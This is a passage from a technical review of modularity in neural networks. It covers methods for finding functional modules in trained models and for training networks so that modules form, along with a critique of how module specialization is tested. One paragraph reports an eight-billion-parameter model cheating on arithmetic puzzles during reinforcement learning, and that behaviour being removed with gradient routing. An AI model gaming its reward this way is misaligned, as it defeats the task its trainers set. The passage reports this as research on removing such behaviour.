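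This is strong evidence of functional specialization in models whose designers had not assigned these functions to any part. GPT-2, which cannot solve the reasoning tasks, showed only the division between language and everything else, so shared vocabulary does not explain the finer divisions. However, even tasks in the same domain mostly use different top neurons, with an overlap of 12.9%, so a domain looks more like several partly overlapping groups of neurons than a single module. Neurons for the different reasoning domains are also in the same middle and late layers, so a map of the layers would not show the divisions between them.

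Han and colleagues chose the domains in advance, whereas Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, derived the groups from the model's behavior. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million passages and recorded the five neurons in each layer that most influenced the next word. They then clustered a graph, as Filan and colleagues did, but they connected neurons that were influential together unusually often rather than neurons that share a large weight.

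The researchers tested each group, which they call a community, on new passages. A community had to be necessary, meaning that removing it changed the prediction, and sufficient, meaning that the prediction stayed the same when they removed nearly all the other feed-forward neurons in the same layers. One community has six neurons in six layers and makes the model choose a word that begins with a vowel after "an". Those layers contain 86,016 neurons, but the prediction stayed largely the same when the researchers kept only these six and four others that each rank among the most influential neurons in more than a fifth of all passages. Removing any one of the six hardly changed the prediction, because the others made up for it.

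Communities of up to 128 neurons passed these tests in at least one layer for 10.3% of passages, compared with 3% for random communities. Most of the classified communities handled small jobs, such as completing stock phrases or making a particular word less likely, and only 3.7% dealt with retrieval and computation. Most of the model's predictions still have no explanation of this kind, but the method may have missed many groups, partly because it examines only the last position in each passage.

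### Features and parameter components

The units of a trained model may be patterns of activity across many neurons rather than groups of neurons. One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by using a different pattern for each feature. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to recover these patterns. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, also covers transcoders and crosscoders, which extract features across several layers.

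These methods are better at describing what a network represents than at dividing it into parts. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) notes that they give no standard way to break a model into reusable mechanisms, partly because one feature can split into several. The number of parts a method finds can also depend on its settings. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct that found a single large module for algorithmic programming when set to find ten modules. When set to find 20, it split that module into several, including one for analyzing and debugging code. Both divisions may be useful, but neither shows how many programming modules the model has.

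Parameter decomposition divides the weights instead. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices:

W ≈ Σ u vᵀ

Each term responds to one pattern in its input, v, and produces one pattern in its output, u. The terms must add up to the original weights, and only a few should be necessary for any given input. The network should also give the same output no matter which unnecessary terms the researchers remove. An earlier method, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), removed terms at random during training, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues search for the removals that would do the most damage.

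Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Many of the terms had recognizable roles, and they used these terms to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions. The most relevant result for modules is that the functional terms usually spanned several attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention layer. Researchers often treat heads as natural parts to study because designers fix them before training.

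The approach assumes that a network's mechanisms add up in its weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which introduced the first version of the method, calls this parameter linearity and reports that the assumption approximately held in the toy networks it studied. Whether it holds in large models is an open question. Bushnaq and colleagues' model is less than a hundredth the size of the one Shilov and colleagues searched.

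### How searching compares with fixing modules in advance

Searching a trained network for modules doesn't reduce its accuracy, because the search leaves the network unchanged. The exception is pruning, which Filan and colleagues used to make clusters clearer. It lowered the accuracy of their smallest network by about two percentage points but didn't visibly harm the larger networks trained on CIFAR-10. Modules fixed before training affect the network from the start. The loss of accuracy can be small, as with the experts that Wang, Bhagia and Min trained to specialize by topic, or large, as with capsule networks on ImageNet. However, a search may leave most of the network unexplained, while a mixture of experts assigns every feed-forward neuron in its expert layers to a module.

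A search can also find boundaries that no designer would have drawn. The community for "an" spans six layers, so no expert could contain it, since an expert sits in only one layer. The masks revealed two separate adders where a designer would probably have built one. Sometimes the two approaches find similar boundaries. *Branch Specialization* reports evidence that networks without branches contain groupings like those in networks with branches, in which case the designer's boundary only makes an existing division visible. The search methods have restrictions too. Each run of Shilov and colleagues' clustering puts a neuron in only one community, even if it takes part in several mechanisms.

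The main risk of searching for modules is finding clusters that have no function. Spectral clustering always returns the number of groups requested, and those groups can reflect memorized noise or redundant copies. Researchers can compare a cluster with shuffled weights and random groups to test whether it could have arisen by chance, but a cluster can pass that test and still have no identifiable function. Fixed modules can have the same problem, as with dead capsules and experts that handle unrelated topics. Ablation is the most direct test in both cases. If a cluster fails, a researcher can try another division of the same network, but changing a fixed boundary usually means training a new network.

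## Training networks to form modules

A search for modules after training can only find the structure that training produced. Several groups have instead changed the training so that modules are more likely to form. Some methods act on the weights, some act on the neurons' activity, and one controls which examples update which part of the network. In each case, the network may meet the new requirement without its modules having separate functions.

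### Charging for long connections

In a brain, a long connection uses up space and energy. In an ordinary artificial network, connections have no length, and the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, introduced brain-inspired modular training, which gives each neuron a position on a flat sheet, with one row per layer, and adds the cost of the connections to the loss:

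loss = prediction error + λ Σ d · |w|

Here w is a weight, d is the length of its connection and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The length is the gap between rows plus A times the sideways distance, measured as a fraction of the layer's width. In the experiments on formulas, A was 2 and the gap was 0.1. A connection straight to the next row therefore has length 0.1, and one that crosses half the layer has length 1.1, so the penalty for the same weight is 11 times as large. If A is 0, all connections have the same length and the penalty varies only with the size of the weights.

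Gradient descent can weaken a long connection but cannot move a neuron to a better position. Every 200 steps, the procedure therefore takes the most strongly connected neurons in each layer and, for each one, makes the swap within that layer that most reduces the total penalty. The weights move with the neurons, so the network's output stays the same.

In one test, a network had to compute x₂² + sin(πx₄) and (x₁ + x₃)³, which have no inputs in common. After training, it had split into two separate halves, one for each formula. Training for modularity reduced accuracy on MNIST slightly, from 98.5% to 98.0%. On three formula tasks, it raised the error by a factor of 1.3 to 11, although the error remained low.

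Modules with separate wiring did not always do different jobs. Another network learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. It formed three parallel modules and got every answer right, but removing one module cut accuracy to 15%, 29% or 34%, depending on the module. Liu and colleagues compare this to majority voting, but in a simple majority vote the two remaining voters would usually still be right. The modules seem to contribute partial evidence about the same answer rather than handle separate parts of the task.

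In *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani (2024) tested whether the method makes circuits easier to find. A circuit is the part of a network that performs a particular function, here detecting closed loops or straight lines in MNIST digits. To find the loop circuit, Nainani ran a network on an 8 and on a 3, copied the activity of one neuron at a time from the first run into the second, and kept the neurons that brought the output closest to the network's output for the 8. Nainani repeated the procedure with a 6 and a 5.

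| Training | Mismatch between circuit and network, loops | Mismatch, lines | Connections left out of the loop circuit | Search time, loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.94 | 7.12 | 86.4% | 95.4 s |
| Penalty on weight size only | 2.34 | 1.38 | 95.5% | 94.3 s |
| Brain-inspired modular training | 1.27 | 1.33 | 98.6% | 93.8 s |

Most of the improvement came from penalizing the size of the weights, regardless of distance. For straight lines, the full method's advantage over that simpler penalty was well within the margin of error. The search was less than 2% faster than in an ordinary network, while the swaps increased memory use during training by about half and made training much slower. The circuit also may not be detecting loops. An 8 differs from a 3, and a 6 from a 5, by a stroke at the lower left, so a detector for that stroke would pass the same test.

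*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle, 2025) applied a similar penalty in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards. The agents moved around small grids, either to reach a goal while avoiding moving obstacles or to find the correct one of two keys. The networks split into modules that each controlled movement along one axis. When the modules first appeared, average success had fallen by 11.4% and 12.5% in the two obstacle games and by 0.8% in the key game. Training took 17% longer, but the networks had at most about a tenth as many parameters.

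To check a module's function, Soligo and colleagues replaced all its parameters with −50. This reduced forward and backward moves by 83% in one network and up and down moves by 95% in another. Part of this reduction comes from the test itself, because a module includes the output neurons for its own moves, and large negative weights there would suppress those moves whatever the rest of the module did. More convincingly, in the obstacle games the share of moves that ended in failure did not rise, so the other modules could still steer. The task also made the division easy, since the input coordinates and output moves were already separated by axis.

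### Rewarding weights inside preset clusters

Brain-inspired modular training leaves open where the modules will form. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, draw the boundaries first and then train the network to respect them. They measure how well it does so with

C = (sum of squared weights inside clusters) / (sum of all squared weights)

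Suppose two weights of 1 lie inside clusters and two weights of 0.5 run between them. C is then 2 / 2.5, or 0.8. Because the weights are squared, one strong connection between clusters lowers C more than several weak ones. The training loss is the prediction error minus λC. This term is much quicker to compute than the eigenvalue penalty that Filan and colleagues tried. The clusters are equal-sized blocks of neighbouring neurons. Choosing them more carefully gave no lasting benefit.

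The loss separated the weights as intended. In Pythia-70m, a small language model divided into four clusters, two rounds of additional training raised C from 0.24, about the level expected by chance, to 0.97.

Golechha and colleagues then tested whether each cluster was sufficient for an answer and whether it was necessary. In an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, one cluster was both sufficient and necessary for recognizing trucks. But when they divided an ordinary network in the same way, its blocks also specialized in certain classes. In Gemma, a language model that they trained on chemistry questions, neither the modular nor the ordinary version showed much specialization, and the modular version answered fewer questions correctly. The results for GPT-2 are hard to use because the paper gives conflicting accounts of whether one cluster was usually enough for a correct prediction.

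The researchers conclude that their modules do not specialize more than those of ordinary networks. A likely reason is that every cluster can receive information about the whole image from the layer below, just as the modules in Mittal and colleagues' experiments all received the same input.

The method did make circuits smaller. For each CIFAR-10 class, the researchers removed connections until only those needed to recognize the class were left. The resulting circuits had 61% more parameters on average in the ordinary network than in the modular one. Removing the connections between clusters cannot explain this difference by itself, because those connections are a tiny part of the whole network. A smaller circuit gives a researcher less to examine, even if it does not correspond to a single module.

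### Minimizing the information that groups share

*Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* describes a method that acts on activity. It divides a recurrent network into two halves and penalizes the mutual information between them. This is difficult to calculate for many neurons, so a second network, T, estimates it. T receives pairs of activity patterns, one from each half, and learns to give higher scores to pairs from the same moment than to shuffled pairs:

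estimate = average of T(real pairs) − log(average of exp T(shuffled pairs))

If the halves are independent, real and shuffled pairs look alike and the estimate is close to zero. The main network's loss is the sum of this estimate, the prediction error and a penalty on squared weights. T gets 20 updates for each update of the main network, so that the estimate keeps up with the changing activity.

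In the first test, the network had to remember two bits, each switched on and off by its own input pulses. All 20 runs succeeded both with and without the new penalty, and the average error did not differ significantly. With the penalty, the tendency of each half of the network to follow a different bit rose from 0.07 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a second test, which required separating the sum of two chaotic signals, the score was 0.49.

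A half that produces only noise also satisfies this objective, because it shares no information with the other half. The paper examines in detail one of the ten runs without a clear modular structure. In that run, one half handled both bits, and the connections of the other had mostly disappeared. The loss has no term to prevent this collapse. The scores are also based on correlations between neurons and outputs, so they do not show that an output depends on a particular half.

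### Choosing which data update which part

Gradient routing avoids the question of what a module will learn by letting the designer decide. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, change the calculation that carries gradients backwards through the network. For each training example, they multiply the gradient on every path by a chosen number α:

routed gradient at v = Σᵤ α(v, u) · (routed gradient at u) · ∂u/∂v

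The sum runs over the neurons u that receive input from v. If α is 1 everywhere, this is ordinary training. If α is 0 on a path, the example cannot update the weights behind it. The loss and the network's answers stay the same, so every part still contributes to the output, but only the chosen parts learn from the example.

In the simplest experiment, a network compressed MNIST digits into 32 numbers and redrew the digits from those numbers. During training, digits 0 to 4 could update only one half of the numbers and digits 5 to 9 only the other half, while a penalty kept the numbers small. The researchers then trained a new decoder on the second half alone. It redrew 5 to 9 but produced nearly the same blur for every digit from 0 to 4, so that half contained almost no information about them. The decoder that used all 32 numbers redrew all ten digits with low error. The separation is not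 trivial, because an ordinary network trained on only five of the digits can also redraw the other five.

The examples do not have to cover everything the designer wants to separate. In a language model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues let the word "California" update only one number in the middle layers' internal vectors. That number also became associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed. They call this absorption. Absorption helps when labels are incomplete, but it can also give the module a broader role than the designer chose.

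Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, used the method to put cheating on puzzles into a removable part of a model. In an arithmetic game, an eight-billion-parameter model cheated in up to 38% of attempts before they removed that part and almost never afterwards. Without that part, its solve rate was still about 16 percentage points higher than before training, as high as with the best alternative methods, so the separation reduced its ability little or not at all.

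This clarity comes from labels, as it does in the medical capsules trained on radiologists' scores. The designer must already know which function to separate and have examples of it.

### Sparse Competitive Modules

Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, tried to obtain specialized modules without telling any module what to learn. Most of their experiments use a small image classifier with three hidden layers of 512 neurons above its convolutional layers. They divide one or more of these layers into modules, usually four. For each image:

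1. Each module's strength is the length of its activity vector, much as the length of a capsule's output indicates whether its entity is present.
2. A softmax turns the strengths into shares. Strengths of 3, 2, 1 and 1 become 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08.
3. The strongest module passes on its activity, and the network sets the others to zero.

The modules start as equal blocks of neighbouring neurons. In the main version, the boundaries are soft and the modules compete for neurons within a fixed budget, so their sizes can change.

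The training loss adds 0.1 times a routing term to the usual classification loss. If q(x) stands for the shares for image x, q̄ for the average shares over a batch of images, and H for entropy, the routing term is

average of H(q(x)) − H(q̄)

The first part rewards a confident choice for each image, and the second rewards equal use of the modules over the batch. With four modules, the extreme cases are:

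| How images use the modules | Average of H(q(x)) | H(q̄) | Routing term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every image divides its shares equally | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0 |
| Every image chooses the same module | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Every image chooses one module, and all are used equally | 0 | 1.39 | −1.39 |

Only the last case lowers the loss, so the term discourages both indecision and collapse. The term doesn't use the class labels, so sorting images by brightness could satisfy it as well as sorting them by content. The labels still influence the choice indirectly, because the classification loss makes images of the same class produce similar activity.

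The main results use CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. The table also shows the mutual information between an image's class and its strongest module, which can be at most 1.39 with four modules.

| Training | ImageNet-100 accuracy | ImageNet-100 information | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.77% | 0.036 | 47.76% | 0.114 |
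| Weight clusters, as in Golechha and colleagues | 57.67% | 0.049 | 49.00% | 0.139 |
| Sparse Competitive Modules | 57.84% | 0.649 | 48.94% | 0.493 |

On ImageNet-100, the new method lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. The differences on CIFAR-100 were within the variation between runs. A learned router of the kind used in mixtures of experts did about as well with four modules, but with 16 its accuracy was 51.0%, compared with 56.8% for the new method.

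The information score of 0.649 is 18 times the ordinary network's, but still less than half the maximum. Knowing which module is active reduces the uncertainty from 100 equally likely classes to the equivalent of about 52, whereas a perfect division would reduce it to 25. The comparison also favours the new method, which is trained so that different images activate different modules most strongly. In the other networks, the strongest block has no special role, and a block could contain detailed class information without its total strength depending on the class.

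The grouping has some meaning, since classes from the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, shared a module about three times as often as expected by chance. The researchers also trained separate networks with four and eight modules. Of the pairs of classes that shared a module in the four-module network, 28% also shared one in the eight-module network, compared with 14% expected by chance. Splitting each of four equal modules evenly in two would have kept nearly half the pairs together, so the eight-module grouping only partly follows the four-module one.

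### Why modules trained together failed alone

The researchers also trained a control network with the same routing term but left all the modules active. Which module was strongest still depended on the class, but accuracy fell sharply when they kept only that module during testing.

This happens because training rewards only the modules' combined output, as with the blended loss that the 1991 mixture-of-experts paper rejected. Suppose that, for a picture of a dog, module A contributes 5 to the score for "dog" and 6 to the score for "wolf", while the other three modules together contribute 2 and −3. The totals are 7 and 3, so the network answers correctly. With A alone, "wolf" wins by 6 to 5. Training did not correct A's mistake because the other modules already compensated for it.

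When the network uses only the strongest module during training, that module has to produce the answer without the others. The classification loss updates only that module within the layer, so it learns to correct its own mistakes. The resulting network instead performs worse when all its modules are active. In one run with modules in the second hidden layer, accuracy was 58.1% with one module active and 53.5% with all four. With modules in the second and third layers, activating all of them reduced accuracy from 59.4% to 36.2%, because the layers above had never received their combined activity.

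The control shows that a module can respond selectively to a group of classes without being able to handle them. This finding matters more than the information score for anyone who hopes to study modules separately.

### What the ablation test shows

Rossigneux and Haroun then removed modules to test whether the network depended on them. They assigned each class to the module that its images selected most often, removed one module at a time, and compared the loss of accuracy on the classes assigned to it with the loss on all others. For the networks without routing, they used the strongest block. The table gives the losses in percentage points.

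| Network and layer | Own classes | Other classes | Gap | Classes assigned to the largest module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive modules, second layer | 22.38 | 11.39 | 10.99 | 28 |
| Weight clusters, second layer | 37.40 | 15.50 | 21.90 | 69 |
| Ordinary, second layer | 32.22 | 21.64 | 10.58 | 39 |
| Competitive modules, third layer | 27.32 | 9.17 | 18.15 | 28 |
| Weight clusters, third layer | 24.48 | 10.59 | 13.89 | 86 |
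| Ordinary, third layer | 19.90 | 13.13 | 6.77 | 45 |

The researchers interpret the positive gaps as evidence that their modules have a causal role in recognizing the classes assigned to them. But in the second layer, the ordinary network has almost the same gap, although its blocks are arbitrary. Some gap is likely in any network, because removing the block that responds most strongly to a class usually removes the largest share of the activity for that class. A positive gap is therefore evidence that the training worked only if it exceeds the gap in an ordinary network.

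The third layer provides better evidence, with a gap of 18.15 points compared with 6.77. The second layer also looks somewhat better as a ratio, since removing a competitive module does twice as much damage to its own classes as to others, compared with 1.5 times in the ordinary network. But these figures come from one training run per method, so it is unclear how much they would vary between runs.

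The weight clusters had the largest gap in the second layer. Rossigneux and Haroun discount this because 69 of the 100 classes went to one cluster. This imbalance is a problem if the aim is to divide the work equally, but it does not rule out specialization. Another cluster had three classes, and removing it lowered the scores by 67 points on those classes and 12 on the others.

The removed modules were also not essential to their classes. The network with competitive modules had an accuracy of about 59%, so after a loss of 22 points it still recognized more than a third of the images in the affected classes. Either many of those images used other modules from the start, or other modules could partly replace the removed one.

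### From responding to a class to having a function

These experiments use the word "specialized" for several different findings. The table separates them.

| Measure | What a high score can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Share of squared weights inside clusters | Few strong connections cross the boundaries | Whether the clusters do different work |
| Correlation between a group and an output | The group's activity carries information about the output | Whether the output depends on the group |
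| Information shared by module and class | The active module helps predict the class | What the module computes |
| Accuracy with only one module active | The module is sufficient for some answers | Whether other modules are sufficient too |
| Loss of accuracy after removing a module | The network relies on the module | Which operation it has lost |

Even a module that passed all these tests for dogs might not have an interpretable function. The output neuron for "beagle" in an ordinary classifier responds to beagles and is necessary for that answer, but its label does not explain how the network recognizes a beagle. Similarly, the name "the dog module" only describes when the module is active. The module might detect fur, ears or the grass that dogs often stand on, or use several unrelated cues in different neurons.

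A claim about a module's function should name an operation and predict how the module will respond when that operation and the class would give different results. If a module detects fur, it should respond more to a fur coat than to a hairless dog. If it detects grass, its response should change more when the background changes than when the animal does. None of the measures in the table tests this, although researchers could add such images to the same ablation experiment. The formula networks of Liu and colleagues are easier to interpret because the researchers knew the correct operations in advance and could compare each half of the network with one of them.
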